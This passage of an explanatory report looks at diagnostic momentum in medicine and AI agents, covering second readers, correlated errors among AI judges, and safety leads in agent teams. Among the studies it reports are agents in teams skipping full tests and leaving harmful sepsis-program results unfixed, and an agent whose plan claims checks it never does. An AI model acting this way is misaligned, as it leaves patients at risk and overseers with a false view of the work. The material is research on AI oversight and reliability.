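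The trial also excluded patients whom another physician had referred with a diagnosis. The accountant in the Basel simulation, whose family doctor had supposedly diagnosed an embolism, would not have qualified. DDX-BRO therefore did not test whether a list can help physicians reconsider a colleague's diagnosis, and its result is not evidence that a list can't.

When patients left the emergency department, 79% of those in the Isabel group and 78% of the others had no alternative to the main diagnosis on record. The residents may have considered Isabel's suggestions and had good reasons to reject them. But a ward doctor who took over would usually have seen a single diagnosis, whether or not the resident had used Isabel.

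The improvement in written cases may not have carried over to real patients because a written case, like the referral letters, supplies the relevant findings, so the only errors left for a list to correct are in reasoning. With a real patient, someone must notice a symptom and enter it before Isabel can match it. The Swiss residents also discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who might have suggested the same alternatives as the program.

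How much a list helps also depends on the cases. Half of the Canadian cases were deliberately hard, but most emergency diagnoses are right to begin with, which leaves less for a list to improve. According to the AHRQ brief, controlled experiments may overestimate even the modest benefits they find. Narrower tools may do better than a program that covers all of medicine. Hautz and colleagues cite a review of reviews which estimated that decision support, mostly for single diseases, improved diagnoses by about 10%.

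### One model in five roles

A language model can usually name more diseases than a tired resident, but getting it to test them is harder. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a system for this at Microsoft, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They first turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step investigations. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests, each with a realistic cost, before it commits to a diagnosis. Another model holds the case file and reveals only what the system requests. If the system requests a test that the original doctors never ordered, this second model invents a plausible result.

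The system has one language model play five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. Of the other three, one chooses tests that distinguish between the candidates, one limits costs and one checks for mistakes.

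In one published transcript, the patient was a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. The system ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, above Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disease of certain immune cells, and lymphoma. It ordered a blood test for IgG4 and, when the result came back normal, moved that disease to the bottom of the list. It then requested a biopsy and leg X-rays to distinguish between the other two. The model with the case file knew the diagnosis and had invented the normal blood result, so real tests may separate the candidates less clearly.

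Nori and colleagues compared the full system with the same models working from a short, plain instruction. With OpenAI's o3, now an old model, accuracy was 81.9% with the system and 78.6% without it. That difference, about ten cases, was not statistically significant, but the system reduced the average cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735 per patient. Most other models improved significantly, and weaker ones gained more.

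These comparisons do not show how much the ranked list or the challenger contributed, because the researchers never removed just one of those roles from the system. The cost savings could come largely from the role that vetoes expensive tests, and some of the accuracy gains could come from more detailed instructions. Nori and colleagues credit the two roles because they read cases where the system and plain o3 disagreed and found that the system had often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction.

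In one of those cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 on its own investigated antibiotic poisoning with a brain scan and other tests and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The system considered toxins available in the hospital in its first round, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. It had listed the right kind of explanation before settling on a diagnosis, and could test it with one cheap question. The example makes the method plausible, but hand-picked cases cannot show how often it works. The 304 cases also included no healthy patients, so nobody could measure how often the extra alternatives would lead to needless tests.

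### Several hypotheses in debugging

Software bugs allow a more direct test, because the eventual fix shows where the bug was. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) describes CogniGent, a system that searches for the code responsible for a bug. After an initial search, a model proposes a possible cause for each suspicious piece of code and rates its confidence. The system drops the least likely causes and gives each remaining one to a separate agent, which tests it by following the connections between pieces of code. A final agent then judges how well the evidence supports each cause.

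The researchers tested CogniGent on 591 bug reports, first whole and then with its parts removed one at a time. They scored each version on how high it ranked the faulty files, with 1 as a perfect score. The full system scored 0.407. It scored 0.379 without the step that proposes hypotheses and 0.360 without the agents that investigate them. Proposing causes without investigating them was therefore slightly worse than investigating code without stated causes. The differences are small, and the test used fairly small open models, but unlike the Microsoft study, it measured what each step adds.

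*VerifyMAS* (2026) found something similar when models had to identify which agent in a team had caused a failure, and how. Models did better when they checked possible errors against the full record of the run than when they named the error directly, even when they reasoned in writing before answering.

Without such a procedure, agents may list alternatives and never examine them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models that diagnose faults in cloud services, gives the example of a model that plans to examine three services but checks only one. The study classes this as anchoring, along with runs in which a model names fewer than two reasonable alternatives. A developer who read only the model's plan would think it had considered all three services.

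*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) reports that agents rarely revised their first hypothesis when debugging systems that run across several computers. They recovered late in only 26 of 124 runs (21%). This figure does not measure how often they were stuck on a wrong hypothesis, because an agent that starts with the right one has nothing to recover from. The paper recommends that agents gather evidence separately for each hypothesis and discard those that fail, but does not test this. *REINS* (2026), which looks for bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, usefully refines this approach. When a test refutes one hypothesis, its agent checks whether the result also rules out others that depend on the same mechanism.

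An agent can consider several hypotheses without discarding the one it inherited. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing software faults in heavy vehicles. Several language-model analysts propose causes, and the system combines them into a ranked list. One analyst works only on the theory of the person who reported the fault. This analyst was used in six of the 12 cases, and its hypothesis reached the final top three every time. In one case, it was the only source of an explanation that both expert reviewers rated highly. Giving the reporter's theory its own analyst therefore preserved a good explanation in that case, but the system may not be testing these theories enough if they always reach the top three.

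Experts accepted a hypothesis in nine of the 12 cases, and in eight of those nine at least two analysts had contributed to it. Without the most useful analyst's hypotheses, the system's best estimate of the fault's location would have been less precise in eight of the 12 cases. This suggests the analysts did not simply duplicate each other, though 12 cases are too few to show how much variety an agent needs.

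A list can also fail because the agent keeps building on an explanation it has already rejected. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models vague requests that later messages clarified. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the vague request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first, although it had equivalent information by the end of both versions. The order may have mattered for other reasons, such as the model giving more weight to recent text. But Lin and colleagues argue that a model can list several interpretations and still carry the wrong one into its final answer, so it also needs to discard what the evidence has ruled out. *DeepRewind* (2026) tries to do this for research agents by tracking which later claims depend on an early commitment.

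### Telling the candidates apart

A list of alternative explanations helps only if it includes the correct one and someone gathers the evidence to tell them apart. In the elderly woman's case, a card listing causes of breathlessness might have led the doctors to consider lung infection as well as heart failure on the first evening. They would still have needed the echocardiogram or her list of medicines to choose between the two.

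The choice of test matters as much as the list. Suppose the agent investigating the nightly report assigns a 60% probability to a slow database, 30% to a table locked by the backup and 10% to everything else. It could raise the time limit and see whether the report finishes, which would happen 80% of the time if either named cause is right and 20% of the time otherwise. Or it could check whether the query is waiting for a lock, which would be true 90% of the time if the backup locked the table, 5% if the database is slow and 10% otherwise. The accompanying table shows how each result would change the starting probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

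| Explanation | At the start | If a longer time limit works | If the query is waiting for a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow database | 60% | 65% | 10% |
| Table locked by the backup | 30% | 32% | 87% |
| Something else | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Even if the longer time limit works, a slow database is still exactly twice as likely as a lock. An instruction to read a source for each candidate explanation, like the one Xiao and Yu tried, helps only if the sources differ on something the agent can check.

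Suppose the agent never thought of the backup and divided all its confidence between a slow database and a network fault. No test could then favour the right explanation, and evidence against a network fault would make the agent more certain that the database was slow, even if neither was the cause. Including "something else" in the list avoids this. When every named explanation fits the evidence badly, the agent's confidence in "something else" rises, which gives it a reason to look for new explanations. None of these studies tested such an entry on its own, but it would be easy to add to a handoff note.

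## Does a second reader help, and should they see the first conclusion?

If a doctor or an agent has overlooked the right explanation, someone else may still think of it. A second reader is a person or model that judges the same case, either after the first reader or in parallel. Several doctors saw the elderly woman with the heart failure label, but each began with the previous doctor's diagnosis, so they protected her less than you would expect from that many doctors.

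The best evidence on second readers comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram, and researchers can later check which women turned out to have cancer.

### What a second reader of a mammogram adds

Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In blind reading, the second reader decides without seeing the first reader's conclusion. In non-blind reading, the second reader can see it. If the two disagree, some programmes recall the woman anyway, while others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides.

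A second reader who doesn't see the first reader's conclusion finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first radiologist found 616 cancers and the second found another 82, raising the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. The second radiologist recalled another 612 women. About one in seven of them had cancer, compared with about one in five of the women the first radiologist recalled.

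A Dutch programme alternated monthly between blind and non-blind reading of 87,487 mammograms to see whether blinding matters. It recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison using the records of 1,119,191 women in England, where disagreements went to arbitration.

| | Dutch, blind | Dutch, non-blind | English, blind | English, non-blind |
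|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 83% | 76% | 82% | 83% |

The last row, sensitivity, also counts cancers that appeared after a clear result. The Dutch researchers looked for these for two years and the English researchers for three, so sensitivity is comparable only within each country.

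In the Netherlands, blind reading led to higher sensitivity. For every 1,000 women, it produced 4.4 more recalls, 0.9 more cancers found at screening and 0.6 fewer cancers that appeared later. The difference in cancers found at screening could be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity probably is not. In England, blind reading led to slightly fewer recalls and made no detectable difference to sensitivity.

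Cooper and colleagues found signs that second readers in England copied first readers' decisions to recall women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recall a woman, the second reader did so about 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the first decision. Copying a mistaken recall does harm in this system because cases that both readers recall usually skip arbitration.

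Dutch second readers may have copied all-clears too. Recalls fell when second readers could see the first decision. The programme recalls anyone either reader flags, so copying an alarm doesn't change the number of recalls, and the fall suggests that second readers raised fewer concerns of their own. Disagreements also made up 29% of recalls with non-blind reading, compared with 57% with blind reading.

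The English result is less certain because most centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.1% compared with 5.4%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy, so some of the difference probably comes from differences between the centres. Still, blind reading was associated with fewer recalls in the six centres that used both methods.

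### What arbitration gives up

Arbitration reduces false alarms, but the arbitrator can overrule the only reader who saw a cancer. The Dutch researchers later asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements. With blind reading, this would have reduced recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% of women and sensitivity from 83% to 76%. Non-blind reading without arbitration had about the same sensitivity but recalled more women (2.8%). However, the third radiologist made these decisions in a study, not in everyday practice.

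Seniority also affects how much a second reader adds. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 cases in Scotland, where second readers start blind but can choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Some of that agreement may be sensible, and pairs who agreed more did not find detectably fewer cancers. But the data came from only 11 readers, and the researchers couldn't tell who had looked at the first opinion.

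### How often do two readers miss the same case?

Suppose each of two readers misses a share p of cancers, and the programme misses a cancer only if both do. If their misses were independent, the share missed by both would be p × p. Real readers tend to miss the same cancers, partly because some tumours are hard to see. The correlation r measures this overlap, from 0 if the misses are independent to 1 if the readers always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is:

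p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from correlation between the readers' misses. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both miss the same 4%, so the second reader catches four-fifths of the first reader's misses. If the correlation r is 0.5, both miss the same 12%, and the second reader catches only two-fifths.

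Blinding the second reader to the first conclusion removes the part of r that comes from copying, but both readers can still miss the same tumour because it is faint or because they had the same training.

When either reader can trigger a recall, two readers who judge more independently find more cancers between them but also recall more healthy women. Suppose each reader wrongly recalls 3% of healthy women. The programme then recalls 5.9% of healthy women if the readers' errors are independent, and about 4.5% if the errors are correlated at r = 0.5.

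### What does AI-supported screening show about independence?

MASAI, the largest trial of AI in breast screening, shows that software can replace much of the second reading, but not whether readers should see each other's conclusions. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned women in Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for mammograms scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. In an early analysis of 80,033 women, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

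*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover about 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, the margin its researchers had set in advance.

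Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a large fall in cancers that appeared later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. The panel thinks many would have, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

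MASAI cannot show whether independence contributed to this improvement. In both groups, second radiologists could see the first radiologist's assessment. The software scored each mammogram without using a radiologist's opinion, but the radiologists knew the score. They may have found more cancers because the software's marks directed their attention, because they took more care with high-risk mammograms, or because the software detected signs they would have missed.

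*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, but it also added a third reader, so the benefit may not have come from blinding. Still, showing radiologists the software's opinion may mislead them. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI opinions influenced radiologists at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

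### What second opinions can and cannot settle

Outside screening, a second opinion usually comes from a doctor who knows the first diagnosis. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care practices had sent to an academic medical centre. The diagnosis stayed the same in 12% of cases, became more precise in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%.

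According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says*, the patients had gone to the Mayo Clinic with conditions serious enough to need another look, so these percentages do not show that primary care is wrong a fifth of the time. Naessens, one of the researchers, warned that the rate would be lower for an ordinary visit to a doctor. The researchers also had no independent way to establish the correct diagnosis, so a changed diagnosis could have been a correction, a new error or a response to symptoms that appeared later.

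Other studies found that second opinions changed the diagnosis less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, cites studies in which the second doctor confirmed 50% to 57% of diagnoses and changed 13% to 15%. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) reports that 13% of 173 patients at a clinic in Utrecht received a new diagnosis, but 56% started a new treatment. A second opinion can therefore be useful even when it leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

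Disagreement alone does not show who is right. Suppose two doctors choose between two diseases and make independent errors. If each is right 80% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the second doctor is right 90% of the time and the first is still right 80% of the time, the second is right in 69% of disagreements. Always accepting the second doctor's answer would therefore be a mistake in almost a third of them. A test that distinguishes the two diseases would be better than deferring to the second doctor.

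Another approach is to combine several independent judgements. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students had written separately for online cases. Combined lists from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual lists, and accuracy rose as groups grew to nine. Groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. But the cases were already organised, so the participants did not have to find the evidence themselves.

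Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes work by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues on more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses. Groups of doctors who combined their diagnoses could beat their best member only if the members were similarly accurate. When their abilities differed too much, it was better to follow the best doctor.

If three doctors make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote between two possible diagnoses is right 90% of the time. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker doctors can outvote the strongest. A hospital or developer therefore needs to know both how accurate and how independent the readers are.

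### Do different models make different mistakes?

A developer can get a second opinion from another model in seconds, but it may repeat the first model's mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models which of two responses was better. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two kinds of instructions each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21.

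The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges by dividing the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the correlation. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5. This measures how much independent information the judges provide, but any three or four of them wouldn't necessarily vote as accurately as all ten.

More capable models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each answered 91% to 93% of one set of questions correctly. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each misses 8%, the formula for two readers gives a joint error rate of about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A second model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes. A majority vote among the three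 was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would reach about 98%.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of this correlation, because several good models would appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the reference answers for the ten weaker judges, and the correlation barely changed. But a few errors in the key would matter more for stronger models, which make few mistakes. By a rough calculation, if 2% of the reference answers were wrong, three otherwise independent models with 92% scores would show a correlation of about 0.2. That would not explain a correlation of 0.56, but it could make the problem look somewhat worse than it is.

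Other evidence suggests that better models make less independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports more overlap between the errors of accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, so combining the two gained little.

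In Hossain's tests, adding five weaker open model judges to six stronger ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed group was right on 91.5% of questions, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. As with Kurvers's doctors, a reader who makes different mistakes can still lower the group's accuracy by making too many.

### Does a clean context make a better reviewer?

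A reviewer with a clean context sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether this helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores below combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real, and a perfect score is 100%.

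| What the reviewer saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The full history, reviewed once | 27.1% |
| The original request and the finished work, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review, reviewed again | 21.7% |

The reviewer with a clean context did better than a model reviewing its work a second time in the same session. It also did slightly better than a single review in the original session, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review, but that result came from one of three runs. Song later excluded another run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files.

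This experiment is a weak test of whether a clean context helps against diagnostic momentum. Song planted the errors after the model had finished, so the history did not contain any reasoning that led to them. If an agent had spent fifty steps arguing that a database is slow, that reasoning would be in its history and could make the conclusion harder to drop. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in the new sessions were in English, which could also have affected the scores.

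Song cites two other studies that suggest models judge their own work poorly. In one, by Panickssery and colleagues, models rated their own outputs above comparable text from other sources, a tendency called self-preference. In the other, Tsui tested 14 open models that did not reason in writing. They often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when Tsui presented them as external input. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

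However, Xiao and Yu's search agents behaved the same whether notes on a dead end were presented as their own or another assistant's. Perhaps models treat a finished answer differently from a list of searches. The newer models in that study may also be less prone to the problem. Still, a fresh copy of the same model may recognise and prefer its own style of answer, so a clean context won't necessarily remove self-preference.

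It can be hard to keep a reviewer blind to the first conclusion. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model check a scientific result without knowing the claimed answer. The researchers removed every figure from the instructions, but the instructions named two files that stated those figures. The reviewer still found six substantial problems that six earlier reviews had missed, including a reported count of 71 that should have been 67. This was a single attempt with no comparison, and the blinding had failed, so it may only show that a seventh review can find something new.

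How much the first conclusion influences a reviewer may depend on what the reviewer can check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied agents that gather evidence before judging another agent's work. Some of these judges received a cue about the verdict. The paper suggests that a cue may have less influence when one test, such as running a program, can settle the question. When the evidence is spread across many files or web pages, a cue can affect both where the judge looks and how it interprets what it finds. This is the paper's interpretation of differences between sets of tasks, not a measured cause.

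### Can a team of agents correct itself?

If two reviewers disagree, letting them discuss the case may not settle it. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) simulated the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a defendant. Twelve copies of a model played the jurors and were given the film's evidence. They failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-4o's jurors averaged at most one vote change per run in every version of the test.

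Llama-4-Scout's jurors changed an average of two votes per run, and six when Ersoz told them to weigh all the evidence fairly and not cling to their first instinct. This instruction had no effect on GPT-4o's jurors. Ersoz suggests that heavier training on human preferences makes models more rigid, but he tested only two models, which differ in many ways, and ran each version of the experiment three times.

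The jurors' stubbornness may also have come from their assigned roles. Ersoz gave each one a personality, biases and arguments from the film, and in most versions an initial vote. An agent told to play an angry man who believes the defendant is guilty might refuse to change its vote to stay in character. The result is still a warning that agents can argue at length without changing their votes. Both models are now old, and newer ones without such roles might behave differently.

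In other teams, nobody checks the complete result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. Their main task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

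With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other versions of Opus and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found.

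Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap, though this does not prove that they caused it. The model that classified the agents' behaviour was also given each program's performance, so its classifications could have had the same hindsight bias as the judgments of Zwaan's physicians. To limit this bias, the researchers required a direct quotation from the record for each behaviour.

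Adding reviews did not reliably solve the problem, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, programmers reviewed one another or the manager did the reviewing. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. Teams did better when one programmer was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to edit any part of it. Across the five Claude models, teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams, and 32 points more when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone.

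These improvements also raised costs, because a program that catches more sepsis by treating more patients is more expensive. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and differences in checking explained less of it. The study used only Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

A safety lead sees the team's work, so the lead's success shows that a reviewer needs responsibility as well as independence. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. If two reviewers each catch only 60% because they expect the other to be careful, together they catch 84% even if their misses are independent, so the second reviewer adds very little. The elderly woman's echocardiogram went unread for days in much the same way.

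### Can a reviewer have the evidence without the conclusion?

In breast screening, a blind second reader loses little because both readers can examine the same images. On a ward, a second doctor who doesn't read the notes avoids the first diagnosis but may also miss evidence that only the first doctor could gather. Similarly, an agent that starts from nothing may have to repeat fifty steps, and it can't repeat any that relied on a log that no longer exists.

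A compromise is to pass on the raw observations first and the conclusion later. For the failed nightly report, the first agent could pass on the log entries and the backup schedule but leave out its conclusion that the database was at fault. The second agent would give its own explanation and choose a test, and could then read the first agent's conclusion in case it contained a good idea.

The first conclusion can influence a reviewer who never sees it, because it affects which evidence the first agent collects. If that agent suspected the database, it may have collected mostly database logs, and a reviewer who sees only those logs will probably suspect the database too. A test order can also reveal a suspicion, as the misled Basel students' requests for D-dimer tests would have. Xiao and Yu's dead-end histories also stated no conclusion, but they made most models less likely to change direction.

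The first agent should therefore pass on its findings, its failed searches and a list of sources it has not opened. The reviewer also needs access to the original logs and enough time to look beyond what the first agent selected. This takes more work than reading a summary, but less than starting again. Someone should also check file names, task titles and earlier reports for hidden conclusions, since even the researchers who were trying to blind their auditor overlooked two files.

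None of these studies has tested this compromise. Song withheld the history of the work, not a diagnosis based on observations. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) set out to compare agents for whom another agent's answer was sealed with agents that received no answer, but that comparison concerns the answer, not the evidence behind it. A direct test would give the same faults to three groups of fresh agents: one starting from nothing, one with the raw observations, and one with the observations and the first agent's conclusion. The conclusion would need to be right in some cases and wrong in others, so that researchers could count the errors each group caught, the correct answers it rejected, and the work it repeated.

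## Can a conclusion be made easy to reopen?

Withholding a conclusion from a reviewer only postpones the problem, because somebody eventually has to act on one. A doctor can't delay all treatment until the diagnosis is certain, and an agent that assumes nothing about the nightly report will never repair it. Another approach is to accept an early conclusion but decide in advance when to check it and how to withdraw it.

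### Checking old labels

*Diagnostic error* (Scott and Crock, 2020), an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, cites a review of older patients listed as having Parkinson's disease, dementia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). Between 11% and 40% of these diagnoses did not meet accepted criteria. Some may still have been right, since a record can lack the test that would confirm a diagnosis. But a doctor who inherits such a diagnosis has less evidence for it than the label implies.

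Scott and Crock recommend verifying a past diagnosis when the illness takes an unusual course or the appropriate treatment doesn't work. They are most concerned about diagnoses that rest on judgement without a specific test. The elderly woman met these conditions by the third night, because her oxygen level had fallen despite treatment for heart failure and nobody had seen her echocardiogram. A scheduled check could have helped sooner. If the first doctor had written "treat heart failure as unconfirmed if there is no echocardiogram by tomorrow morning", the missing result alone would have been a reason to reconsider.

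A correct old label can also mislead. Scott and Crock describe a woman with long-standing anorexia nervosa who had weight loss, stomach pain and diarrhoea. Her doctors blamed an irritable colon and laxative misuse, and gave too little weight to rectal bleeding and a blood test that suggested inflammation. She also had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Rechecking the anorexia diagnosis would only have confirmed it. Her doctors needed to check whether it explained her new symptoms. The same check was needed for the veterans whose known heart failure drew attention away from lung clots.

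### Triggers and feedback

Hospitals can also wait for a trigger, an event that is easy to find in routine records and suggests that an earlier diagnosis may have been wrong. Examples include an unplanned return within 3, 7 or 14 days and a move to intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that little is known about how well these triggers detect diagnostic errors. A trigger can flag a patient who returns because a correctly diagnosed illness got worse, and it can miss a misdiagnosed patient who recovers without coming back.

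Marcin and colleagues tested a more direct trigger, a later diagnosis that differs from the first. They compared the emergency diagnosis of each of the 1,204 emergency patients in the DDX-BRO trial of Isabel with the latest diagnosis recorded within 14 days. Hospitals already code diagnoses using an international classification, which is arranged as a tree. Two kinds of high blood pressure are on neighbouring branches, while a heart disease and a lung disease are far apart. The program counts the steps between the codes for the patient's two diagnoses and flags the case if there are too many.

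Physicians who compared the same pairs found a real discrepancy in 101 cases. When the program flagged every pair at least two steps apart, it caught all 101 and wrongly flagged another 162. A hospital would need to review 263 cases instead of 1,204. In 88 of the false alarms the diagnosis had become more precise, and in 60 the patient had developed a complication nobody could have foreseen. When the program flagged only pairs at least five steps apart, it caught 90% of the discrepancies. By a rough calculation, a hospital would then review about 200 cases and miss about ten discrepancies.

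These results show that the program can detect a changed diagnosis, though a change is not always an error. The physicians agreed only moderately about which changes mattered. As in the earlier Swiss comparisons, a wrong diagnosis that nobody changes goes undetected. Of the 1,204 patients, 303 went home and had no documented follow-up care, and Marcin and colleagues assumed that the diagnoses of such patients had not changed.

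A comparison after 14 days often comes too late for the patient, but the doctor can still learn from it. The resident who first suspected heart failure in the elderly woman had finished the shift and might never have heard about the tuberculosis unless somebody told them. Scott and Crock note that doctors are unreliable judges of their own accuracy and can be just as confident about hard cases as easy ones. They cite evidence that learning about outcomes and reflecting on errors improves later diagnoses.

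### Why is a penicillin allergy easier to disprove than most labels?

Penicillin allergy is the best example of a label that hospitals have learned to remove. *Clearance of penicillin allergies via direct oral provocation testing (DOPT)* (Dore, Otto and colleagues, 2025) states that about 10% of people in the United States report a penicillin allergy. Many of these labels date from childhood. *Real-Life Application of the Penicillin Allergy Decision Rule (PEN-FAST) Score* explains that doctors often mistake a viral rash for an allergy, or record an upset stomach as one. Later doctors see the label and prescribe something else, so the patient never takes the penicillin that could show the label is wrong.

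When doctors do test the label, it usually turns out to be wrong. The systematic review *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling* includes an Australian study in which 91% of 622 labelled patients tested negative. Routine checking therefore makes much more sense for these labels than for the Swiss emergency diagnoses, about nine in ten of which matched the final diagnosis.

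A false label also does harm, because doctors may replace penicillin with antibiotics that kill a wider range of bacteria and encourage resistance. Dore and colleagues cite studies that associate the label with a 50% higher risk of infection after surgery and a 14% higher risk of death. Some of this difference may arise because people with the label are less healthy in other ways.

The traditional way to remove the label was a skin test by a specialist, followed by a dose of penicillin by mouth. The PALACE trial tested whether low-risk patients could skip the skin test. *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 377 adults in North America and Australia who scored as low risk on PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule based on patient history. The researchers randomly assigned 187 to take penicillin directly and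 190 to have the skin test first.

One patient in each group had an allergic reaction within an hour. The confidence interval for the difference extended about 1.2 percentage points either side of zero, well within the researchers' 5-point margin. Over the next five days, there were nine possible immune reactions with the direct dose and ten with the skin test, none serious. Most participants had the lowest risk scores, so the trial provides little evidence about riskier histories. *Amoxicillin Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions* reports that a direct dose also appears reasonably safe for some patients with such histories once ten years have passed since the reaction.

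Dore and colleagues reviewed studies of an even simpler version, in which staff who were not allergy specialists gave a single 250 mg dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and watched the patient for an hour. Of 1,786 low-risk patients, 66 (3.7%) had a reaction, mostly a rash, and none had a severe one. In a group that size, the true rate of severe reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 600. The studies had no comparison groups, and staff may have chosen unusually safe patients.

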